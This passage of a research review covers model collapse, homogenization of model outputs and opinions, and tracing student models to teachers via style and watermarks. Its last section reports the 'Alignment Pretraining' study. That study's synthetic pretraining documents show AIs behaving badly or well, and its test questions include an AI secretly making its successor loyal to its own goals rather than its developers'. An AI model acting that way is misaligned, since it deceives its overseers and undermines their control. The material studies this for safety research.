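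Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that diversity falls fastest in creative tasks, but their figures only partly support this. Stories lost the most vocabulary in the first pass, but between the first and sixth models, distinct three-word sequences fell by only 13% in stories, compared with 28% in news and 39% in abstracts. The sampling settings may be responsible. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 for stories, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.3 for news, so sampling sharpened the models' word probabilities least for stories.

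The abstracts also show how repeated retraining can exaggerate a pattern in the training data. The human-written abstracts in the dataset, which came from computational linguistics, often link to code or data. By the third generation, the model filled a sample abstract with one link after another.

In a variation on the story task, making a fifth of each training set new human stories only slightly reduced the decline. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from real data for a 125-million-parameter GPT model retrained on Wikipedia text. The share of distinct word sequences fell almost to zero without real data but held up when real data made up a tenth of the training data. The two results are compatible. The first story model trained only on human text, but its output was already far less varied than that text, so adding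 human stories later could at best restore the first model's level of variety. The Wikipedia loop without real data fell much further, so real data had more decline to prevent.

### How the human data affects the loss

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, came closer to conditions on the web by training on a growing pool of human and model-generated text. In each of 20 generations, they picked one of four small models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) at random and fine-tuned it on 4,000 texts from the pool. They then added the model's own texts to the pool, along with new human ones.

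With a collection of tweets, quality and diversity barely changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. They fell more at an eighth and a quarter, and the losses levelled off at about a half. Both fell with one set of Reddit posts, but neither fell much with another. With Wikipedia paragraphs, the largest drops came at intermediate shares of synthetic text, which the researchers tentatively attributed to how the models' biases interacted with the human text.

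To find out why, they divided four of the collections into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each, with an eighth or a quarter synthetic text. They then used regressions to relate the losses to properties of the human text. Overall, quality fell more when the human texts were long or had a varied vocabulary, and less when they were well written or covered varied subjects. Vocabulary was the most consistent factor, with a significant effect in 11 of 18 regressions. This may be because a small model fine-tuned on a few thousand texts fails to learn a wide vocabulary, so more is lost when the human texts have one. But these are correlations across existing clusters, and the researchers did not vary one property while holding the others constant.

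They also trained 200 chains on mixtures of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. They found 21 significant effects in their regressions, but a property of one kind of text affected the output in another in only three. They tested 72 such cross-effects at the 5% threshold, so chance alone would produce three or four. Good encyclopedia articles in a training set apparently do little to prevent a decline in generated forum posts, and an average over the whole corpus could hide a loss in one part.

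The political lean of the text shifted too. Kovač and colleagues built five sets of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing, and used Llama 3.3 70B to rate the political lean of the models' output. Models trained on strongly partisan sets produced more moderate tweets over the generations, as neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. Output from a moderately left-wing set moved further left, and output from a moderately right-wing set crossed to the left. All three results are consistent with the chains drifting toward a single point slightly left of centre, although the location of that point depends on what Llama rates as neutral.

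### Surface markers and deep grammar

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, found that some features of language grow when a model is repeatedly trained on its own output, so the loop does more than remove things. Liu had five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters each write 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, then trained each model on its own texts and repeated the process ten times. Unlike Guo, Shang and colleagues, Liu continued training the same model instead of starting from a fresh copy.

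Liu chose 17 features in advance and ranked them by "structural depth", the number of nested grammatical relations that each one requires. "However" and "perhaps" have a depth of 0, because they can go into a sentence without changing the rest of it. A regular past tense has a depth of 1, a question or a passive has a depth of 2, and the subjunctive has a depth of 3. In the smallest model, GPT-2, the changes per token were:

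| Feature | Depth | Change after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linking words such as "however" | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tenses | 1 | +80% |
| Relative clauses | 2 | −28% |
| Passives | 2 | −56% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

Across all five models, a feature's depth had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how fast it declined, compared with 0.23 for how rare or common it was at the start. When Liu trained GPT-2 on new human text in every round instead, the correlation with depth was close to zero, so repeated fine-tuning alone does not produce the pattern.

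Standard measures of complexity did not show the loss. In GPT-2's output, grammatical trees became 45% deeper, and the number of embedded clauses per sentence rose by 33%. Both measures can rise even as relative clauses become rarer per token, if sentences get longer.

The title's claim is stronger than the evidence in some respects. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was not statistically significant, and it was even weaker in three shorter runs. Deep grammar also persisted in the largest model, where features with a depth of 0 grew by 345% on average, while those with a depth of 2 fell by only 3% and subjunctives rose by 4%.

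The growth of linking words also depends on how the text was sampled. When Liu sampled directly from GPT-2's probabilities for five rounds, features with a depth of 0 or 1 fell by about 11% and those with a depth of 2 fell by 26.5%. The deeper features still fell more, but neither group grew on average. Liu's main runs also used a setting that penalizes repeated tokens, which may explain why the share of different words in each stretch of 100 rose from 89% to 98%. That figure is implausible for ordinary English, where "the" alone occurs several times in 100 words.

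### Model collapse as cultural evolution

Psychologists were studying closed loops long before language models existed. In experiments on iterated learning, one person learns a small invented language, and the next person learns from what the first one produces. The language gradually becomes more regular and easier to learn. It can also degenerate until a few words stand for everything, unless participants have to communicate with it, which keeps it expressive.

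Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether language models behave in the same way. They ran ten generations with LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, using five random seeds. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy on those passages alone.

The study tracked 50 grammatical constructions and used entropy to measure their variety. In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter kept 32% of their original entropy and the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared first, while simple subject-verb-object sentences survived. These results agree with the theory that rare items disappear first, and partly with Liu's ranking, though Liu considers depth more important than frequency. Lower temperatures also left less variety, as expected from sharpening. After ten generations,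 the entropy was 3.52 bits at a temperature of 1, 3.14 bits at 0.8 and 2.61 bits at 0.5.

The models also began to regularize verbs. The share of regular forms in a fixed set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%, with similar changes in German and Turkish. By the third generation, "wringed" was replacing "wrung", while the much more common "went" mostly survived. Sampling loss could remove "wrung" and sharpening could make it rarer, but neither would favour a form that hardly anyone writes. This suggests a third influence, a bias toward regular patterns in the model itself. The result is surprising, since every generation started from a pretrained model whose training data must have included "wrung" many times, and other researchers should try to repeat it.

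The researchers' main test measured systematicity, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar grammar. They predicted that it would first rise, as the language became more regular, and then fall. In LLaMA-2 it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To rule out that the model was merely cleaning up messy human text, they repeated the test with artificial text that was already regular. Systematicity again rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54. This is weak confirmation, because runs that differed only in their random seed could end as much as 0.04 apart.

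The evidence on filtering is more convincing. In one version, a larger model scored each passage on tests such as whether a reader could extract correct answers from it, and the researchers kept the best 70%. After ten generations, systematicity was 0.48 and the entropy of the constructions was 4.28 bits instead of 3.14. Keeping a random 70% made almost no difference.

Guo, Shang and colleagues found the opposite with their synthetic stories. Removing the 20% that a classifier scored as least acceptable English made the loss of diversity considerably worse. Their filter selected for conventional sentences, so it removed unusual ones, which is another form of sharpening. The other filter selected for informative passages, so it could keep unusual sentences that made sense.

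### What small closed loops reveal about large models

| Study | Models | Loop | Rounds | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aranberri and Pascual | Small translation systems | Machine-made Spanish replaces the old; new English each time | 10 after the baseline | Distinct words | −17.15% in the first pass, −0.94% in the second |
| Guo, Shang and colleagues | 350 million parameters | Replacement | 6 | Diversity of words, grammar and meaning | Words and, in two of three tasks, grammar narrow; meaning barely changes |
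| Kovač and colleagues | 1 to 1.7 billion | Accumulation, usually with new human text | 20 | Quality and diversity of meaning | Loss depends on the share of synthetic text and on the human data |
| Liu | 124 million to 2.8 billion | Replacement | 10 | Frequency of 17 features | Surface markers grow relative to deep grammar |
| Guo, Wu and Yiu | 7 billion | Replacement | 10 | Entropy of 50 constructions | Rarest quarter keeps 32%, most common quarter 88% |

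These experiments differ from commercial model training in ways that mostly exaggerate the damage. Four of the five used replacement, at least for the language they measured. All but the translation experiment fine-tuned an existing model on a small set of texts, whereas a developer pretrains on trillions of tokens.

Sampling loss depends heavily on the size of the training set. In Liu's experiment, each generation wrote 768,000 tokens. A word that makes up one in a million tokens has a 46% chance of being absent from a set that small, while in a trillion tokens we would expect it a million times. We therefore can't infer much about large-scale training from how fast rare words vanished in these loops.

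Sharpening does not depend on the amount of text, so a developer who generates at a low temperature should expect some narrowing at any scale. The loss in the first pass is more relevant than the later losses, because any corpus that contains model-generated text has been through at least one pass, even without a chain of models. But the size of that first loss will not match the 17.15% of the Spanish experiment, because newer models reproduce more of the variety in human language.

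More realistic training gives milder results. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens, using different mixtures of web and synthetic text. Rephrased web pages caused no visible degradation. With enough training data, a mixture containing one-third synthetic textbooks did better than web text alone, but one containing two-thirds did worse. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that performance held up over one to three rounds when 10% to 20% of the data was synthetic, and declined as the share rose toward 50%. Text from several models may also be safer than text from one, since *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a mixture of sources helped preserve vocabulary.

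Kang and colleagues trained for only one round and judged their models by average prediction error. That average can stay low even as rare items disappear, as glasses did from the generated faces. None of these studies retrained a large model on mixed data for several generations and then counted rare words and constructions. Until one does, the total collapse seen in some small retraining loops looks unlikely for large models, but a gradual loss of rare language remains plausible.

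## Measuring whether style, opinions and values converge

Language can narrow without any retraining. If different chatbots give similar answers, or people who write with chatbots start to sound alike, new text becomes less varied before anyone trains a model on it. Researchers call all of this homogenization, but the word covers four effects that need separate measurements:

| Effect | What to compare | Common measures |
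|---|---|---|
| Repetition within one model | Many answers from one model to the same prompt | Average similarity of pairs, share of the most common answer |
| Similarity between models | Answers from different models to the same prompt | Average similarity of pairs from different models |
| Similarity between people who write with models | Texts by people with and without a model's help | Average similarity between authors, number of distinct arguments |
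| Narrowing of opinions | Positions on disputed questions | Shares of texts that support, oppose or stay neutral |

One effect can occur without the others. People can share a style and disagree about politics, for example.

Most studies of the first three effects compare embeddings. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

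Unrelated texts score close to 0, and identical texts score 1. The measure combines subject, wording and ideas in one number, so two texts on the same topic can score high even if they make different points.

### The same favourite answer with a different spread

Suppose two models each write many metaphors about time, and both compare it to a river in 60% of their answers. Model A compares it to a weaver in the other 40%. Model B divides its other 40% equally among eight comparisons, none of them a weaver. A useful summary is the effective number of answers:

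e^H

Here H is the entropy of the answers' shares, calculated with natural logarithms. The result is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Effective number of answers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Chance that two random answers match | 52% | 38% | 40.5% |

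The two models would look identical in a study that recorded only each model's most common answer, although B's answers are more than twice as varied by the second measure. The mix of both models' answers is less varied than B's answers alone, so adding text from a second model can make a corpus less varied.

### Repetition within models and similarity between them

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

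Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Two versions of Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

These scores are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers to different requests, partly because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison by pairing answers from the original data that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and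 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all same-request pairs in the original study, 61% scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggested, but some of it remains.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors about time and saw two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in answers from 43 of the original models, rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%. The other comparisons were each rare, and many came from a single model that answered with lists. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested on newer models.

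Neither study shows whether the models are less varied than people, because neither has human answers to the same requests. People, too, have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use the submissions because they suspected that models had written most of them. Some models may even vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares models with a target set of texts and reports that outputs can be more diverse than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

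Models can be similar even though a classifier can identify which chatbot wrote a response with 97% accuracy. For example, two models can both compare time to a river and still differ consistently in wording and formatting. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or contamination with synthetic data may cause the similarity, but they did not test either explanation. Contamination would fit Wei and colleagues' theory that exchanging synthetic data makes models more alike. This evidence concerns wording and ideas and does not measure whether models agree on disputed questions.

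### People who write with models

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several experiments that compare people who write with a model's help to people who write without it. Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The essays were more similar across authors in both style and content, with less varied vocabulary and key points. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated individual stories higher when the writers had received story ideas from a model. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) reports that the stories also became more alike. The problem could persist partly because each writer gains from using the model, while the loss appears only across the whole collection.

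Exposure to AI-generated text does not always make people's ideas converge. In an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), seeing many AI-generated examples made a group's ideas more diverse and did not significantly change individual creativity.

Convergence can also have a direction, which an average similarity score does not show. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles, much as a source language influences a translation. Detecting this shift requires comparing Indian participants' writing with and without AI help, and comparing both with the writing of a Western reference group. The result is strong evidence about style and cultural conventions, but a person can adopt a Western style without adopting Western opinions.

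Sourati and colleagues make a broader claim about language as a whole in a 2025 study, *The shrinking landscape of linguistic diversity in the age of large language models*. Sourati and colleagues also argue, in a 2026 synthesis cited by Liapis and Panagopoulos, that models homogenize human expression and thought. The claim about thought goes well beyond the claim about expression. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that most experiments on AI-assisted writing cover single sessions or limited samples, so these experiments do not show that a community's language has changed permanently.

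A few studies measure opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write with a model set up to favour one side of a debate. The arguments in their texts shifted toward that side, as did the attitudes they later reported. This shows that a biased assistant can influence its users' opinions, but not that ordinary assistants all influence them in the same direction.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which comes closer to ordinary use, reports that extensive AI use led to a 70% change in the stance of essays, from for or against to neutral. If participants chose how much to rely on the model, people without a firm view may have relied on it more, which would exaggerate the effect. The same study found that models roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language when they edited people's essays. A text can therefore become more emotional while its position weakens,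 so measuring only one of these would miss the change in the other.

### Why preference training may favour typical text

Preference training is a plausible cause of repetition, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the score that a rater gives to an answer y as

reward(y) = quality(y) + α · log p(y)

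Here p(y) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the answer, used as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence between the two models. The best possible result is

p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality(y)/β)

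When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the first matters. This is sharpening, equivalent to sampling the pretrained model at a temperature of 1 / (1 + α/β). If α equals β, that temperature is 0.5, and two equally good answers that the pretrained model gave 70% and 30% of the time would appear 84% and 16% of the time. Training builds this change into the model, so it occurs even when a developer samples at a temperature of 1.

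*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

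The model seems to retain the variety. When the researchers asked for five answers with their probabilities instead of one, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, recovering about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar contrast. On prompts where every option should have been equally likely, more than 94% of calls produced the same option.

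Other stages of training also reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that diversity falls most during fine-tuning in some model families and during preference training in others. Sometimes the source is a specific set of examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Typicality bias is a credible cause of sharpening, but a developer should also check the fine-tuning examples.

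### Which training stage sets a model's stances

Preference training can narrow a model's style while leaving its opinions largely unchanged. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured opinions during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and found 92% agreement.

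In one study, researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on either WildChat, which contains people's conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which consists of synthetic instructions and answers. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The models' answers shifted in the same directions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, nearly reaching its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points.

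Two models with different pretraining can thus acquire similar stances from the same fine-tuning data, even when nobody chose the data for its opinions. (Whether a student takes over its teacher's traits from unrelated text is a separate question.)

Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which understates them for some topics. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with the training algorithm PPO and 27 points with SimPO, but only 1 point with DPO.

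They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in things like length and tone. To test this, they had a model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO did not change it. Preference training can therefore shift opinions when the paired answers take opposing stances, but the effect depends on the algorithm. The typicality results come from ordinary preference data, so they are mainly evidence about style.

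### Bias in biographies under three retraining regimes

Values also appear in the associations a model makes, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested whether retraining strengthens such associations in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026). They began with 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on them. They then compared three regimes over several rounds:

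- A control model kept training on the human biographies.
- In the restart regime, the latest model wrote new biographies, and a fresh copy trained on them.
- In the recursive regime, the latest model wrote new biographies and continued training on its own text.

The model wrote either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human biography or by imitating three complete examples. To measure bias, the researchers had each model choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession they calculated

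gap = share of men classified correctly − share of women classified correctly

and averaged the squared gaps. Training on the human biographies had already raised this score from 10.3 to 13.2. The table shows what happened next, with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, for comparison:

| Regime and writing method | Bias score: start → round 1 → round 5 | MMLU: start → round 5 |
|---|---|---|
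| Restart, continuing biographies | 13.2 → 17.5 → 17.9 | 42.1% → 39.1% |
| Restart, imitating examples | 13.2 → 16.4 → 18.9 | 42.1% → 37.3% |
| Recursive, continuing biographies | 13.2 → 15.8 → 19.4 | 42.1% → 32.1% |
| Recursive, imitating examples | 13.2 → 16.4 → 13.5 | 42.1% → 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first row best supports this, because the bias score rose by more than four points in the first round while MMLU accuracy did not change. But the score then fell to 14.2 in the third round and rose to 18.3 in the fourth, so a change of four points could be partly noise.

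Their other evidence is that perplexity improved while bias grew. However, they calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so a lower value may only mean that the synthetic biographies had become more predictable.

The last row shows another problem with the score. Bias returned almost to its starting value, but MMLU accuracy had fallen to about the 25% expected from guessing. A model that makes more mistakes about everyone can appear fairer, so a bias score should be reported with an accuracy score. The changes in the recursive runs that continued biographies are still worrying, because the gap for nurses increasingly favoured women and the gap for professors increasingly favoured men, as we would expect if retraining sharpens associations already in the data.

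### When people choose which outputs to keep

People do not publish everything a chatbot writes. They discard some answers and post others, so the model-generated text on the web has already passed through human selection, or curation. A standard model of curation gives each of K candidates a reward r and assumes that a user picks candidate s with probability

P(s) = e^r(s) / (e^r(1) + … + e^r(K))

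According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that a model repeatedly trained on its own curated output can converge to the outputs with the highest expected reward. This convergence can eliminate a minority view, even though it sounds like good news for alignment.

Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and users see two random answers at a time. When the answers differ, 60% of users choose A. If a is A's share in one generation, its share in the next is

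a² + 2a(1 − a) · 0.6

A's share rises from 50% to 55% after one generation and 89% after ten, and eventually approaches 100%. The same happens if 60% of users always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, so the output becomes almost all A even though users still disagree. If half of every training set is human text that remains evenly divided between A and B, A's share settles at about 55%.

Curation can also fail to give users what they want. Zhang and colleagues studied two models that train on each other's curated output. In an experiment with small images, one model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Adding 2,000 curated images to each of the warm model's training rounds made its output warmer when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but less warm in a setting where that share was larger.

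Their theory shows that this reversal is possible even when the curated data alone would move the model in the intended direction. Suppose a chatbot's users select frank answers, which also tend to be long, and this selection adds one point of frankness and two points of length. A second model rewrites the long answers in a blander style. The chatbot then trains on the rewrites and loses 0.8 points of frankness for every added point of length. Its net change in frankness is 1 − (0.8 × 2) = −0.6 points, so it ends up less frank.

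No one has demonstrated this with language models yet. In their one text experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained each of two small Qwen models only on data from the other's task, and each model's score on its own task barely changed. The theory also treats users' preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and studies loops in which a model's output gradually changes what users prefer. If that happens, high user satisfaction is weak evidence that a model has preserved the views people started with.

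### Telling wanted convergence from lost disagreement

Some convergence is desirable. Every model should give the same boiling point for water and refuse to help someone poison a neighbour. A measure of diversity is therefore useful only alongside a target for how much the answers to a given question should vary.

On settled factual questions, models should converge on the correct answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which, after alignment training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, produced answers that all had the same meaning. Liu treats this as collapse, but it is a success wherever the shared answer is correct. For unsettled factual questions, however, Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research showing that groups investigate better when their members do not agree too early.

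For a disputed question, a better target is the range of positions that informed people hold. Jiang and colleagues' data offers a way to estimate this range, because they collected 25 human ratings for each answer or pair of answers. A wide split among raters shows disagreement to preserve. Jiang and colleagues also found that automated raters, including the kind developers use in preference training, matched human ratings less well where people disagreed, which is also where training could do the most harm to legitimate disagreement.

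Safety norms fall between the two cases. A corpus can contain only the view that a model should not help a poisoner and still include different views on how much it should tell a worried parent about toxic plants.

A model can match the range of human positions by presenting several of them in one answer, rather than picking an opinion at random for each user. Such answers might have similar embeddings and all count as neutral in a study like *Value Drifts*. An answer that avoids the question would also count as neutral. To distinguish the two kinds of answer, a researcher has to record which positions each answer explains and whether people who hold them would accept the explanation.

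A model that never mentions a minority position in its usual answers has not lost that position if it can still explain it when asked. But if a student model is trained only on those usual answers, its training data won't contain the position. Someone judging a corpus therefore has to check which views appear in the text, rather than which views the teacher model can explain.

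## Testing what behaviour a later model takes over

A model trained on a corpus may not take over every habit or opinion found in it. To test which ones it does, researchers train student models on text from a known teacher model and compare them with students trained on other data. The results are clearest for traits visible in the text, such as style and claims, and most disputed for traits that readers can't detect there.

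### Tracing a student to its teacher

The style of a student model can reveal which teacher model's text it was trained on, though simple comparisons of wording may miss this. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from five larger models, then tried to identify which of the five had taught each student. Similarity of wording was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.52 compared with 0.5 for chance. The true teacher also did not consistently assign its student's text a higher probability than the other models did.

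Grammar was more useful for identifying the teacher. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech, the same kind of feature that identifies translations. It identified the correct teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Word sequences did slightly better than grammar only when the students had learned to follow general instructions.

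Tracing becomes much more accurate when the tester has an earlier version of the suspect model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from each candidate teacher and calculate

score(teacher) = average of [log p_student(token) − log p_earlier(token)]

Subtracting the earlier version's log-probability matters because some teachers write text that any model can predict easily. Suppose teacher A's text has an average log-probability of −0.8 under the student and −0.9 under the earlier version, while teacher B's has −1.2 and −1.7. B is the more likely teacher because its text gained 0.5, compared with 0.1 for A's, even though the student gives A's text the higher probability.

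Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved. The score picked the right teacher out of four for all 19, while the student's probabilities alone did so for only two. In a separate check on one small student, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The score also picked DeepSeek R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from it. It failed for all seven when the researchers used only R1's final answers. This is a serious limitation because many commercial models hide their reasoning.

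It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the suspect model's teacher. Rawat and colleagues' threshold was right 83% of the time for new students of familiar teachers but only 61% for unfamiliar teachers, where guessing would give 50%. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, set the threshold by training their own comparison models, some on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. In a small preliminary study, this method detected every distilled model with a false-positive rate of 2%.

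A student can also copy how its teacher carries out a task. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student trained on recordings of it fixing software. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but less evenly, so the entropy of its actions was 0.41 bits lower. That looks like sharpening, although we can't tell from one pair of models how common this is.

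### Watermarks that survive training

Watermarks provide a cleaner test of how faint a pattern a student model can still pick up, because the tester knows what to look for. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the older Llama 1 on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples. They then tested the fine-tuned model for traces of the watermark. They call a watermark "radioactive" if it leaves a trace in the student.

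The ordinary watermark test is weak at detecting whether a student model was trained on a teacher's watermarked text. The list of favoured "green" tokens changes with the preceding tokens, so the student can learn a preference only in contexts that appeared in its training text. Sander and colleagues gave the student watermarked text from the teacher and checked at each position whether the student predicted a green token. They counted each combination of context and token only once, because repeated combinations had produced false alarms.

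When 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, the test gave a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times, even though the testers did not use the student model's training text. When they could see only the student's output, at least 10% of the fine-tuning text had to be watermarked. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace but did not erase it. For a student trained on 10% watermarked text, the probability of getting the result by chance rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

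Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test that also needs only the suspect's text:

1. They have the teacher answer a set of prompts with its real watermark key and again with each of 999 decoy keys.
2. For each set of answers, they calculate how the weights of a small, fixed model would have to change to make that text more probable. They do the same for the suspect's answers.
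3. They remove the changes that text from unwatermarked models also calls for.
4. They rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining change matches the suspect's.

If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. At that false-positive rate, with a watermark that depends on one preceding token, the test caught 79% of 1,200 student models trained on mathematical reasoning, compared with 29% for Sander and colleagues' method. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the detection rates fell to 45% and 1.3%.

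The new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was watermarked, or when the testers asked student models trained on mathematics to chat. Later training can also hide the trace. After fine-tuning on clean reasoning text, the new test flagged 3% of the students at a threshold that would flag 5% by chance, while the older method still flagged 39%. A third test, which used the students' internal probabilities and their original training text, flagged 92%, so the trace had survived in the models even though it hardly showed in their writing.

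A watermark trace proves that a student learned from a particular teacher, but not that it adopted any of the teacher's opinions or habits. The trace also suggests how much a pattern's share of the training data matters. Since model-generated text on the web comes from many models, one developer's watermarked text would rarely make up 10% of a corpus.

### What the training text claims about AI

Explicit claims in training text can change a model's choices, and the best evidence comes from text about AI itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed mainly in the text about AI that they trained on:

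- One model trained on unfiltered web text.
- Another trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data.
- Two more trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents the AI behaves badly, and in the other's it behaves well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles but not those in the questions based on textbooks. The researchers used the textbook questions to test whether any effect carried over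 to new situations.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, including for models that met the synthetic documents only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end:

| Text about AI | Before post-training, article questions | Before, textbook questions | After, article questions | After, when also told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
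|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

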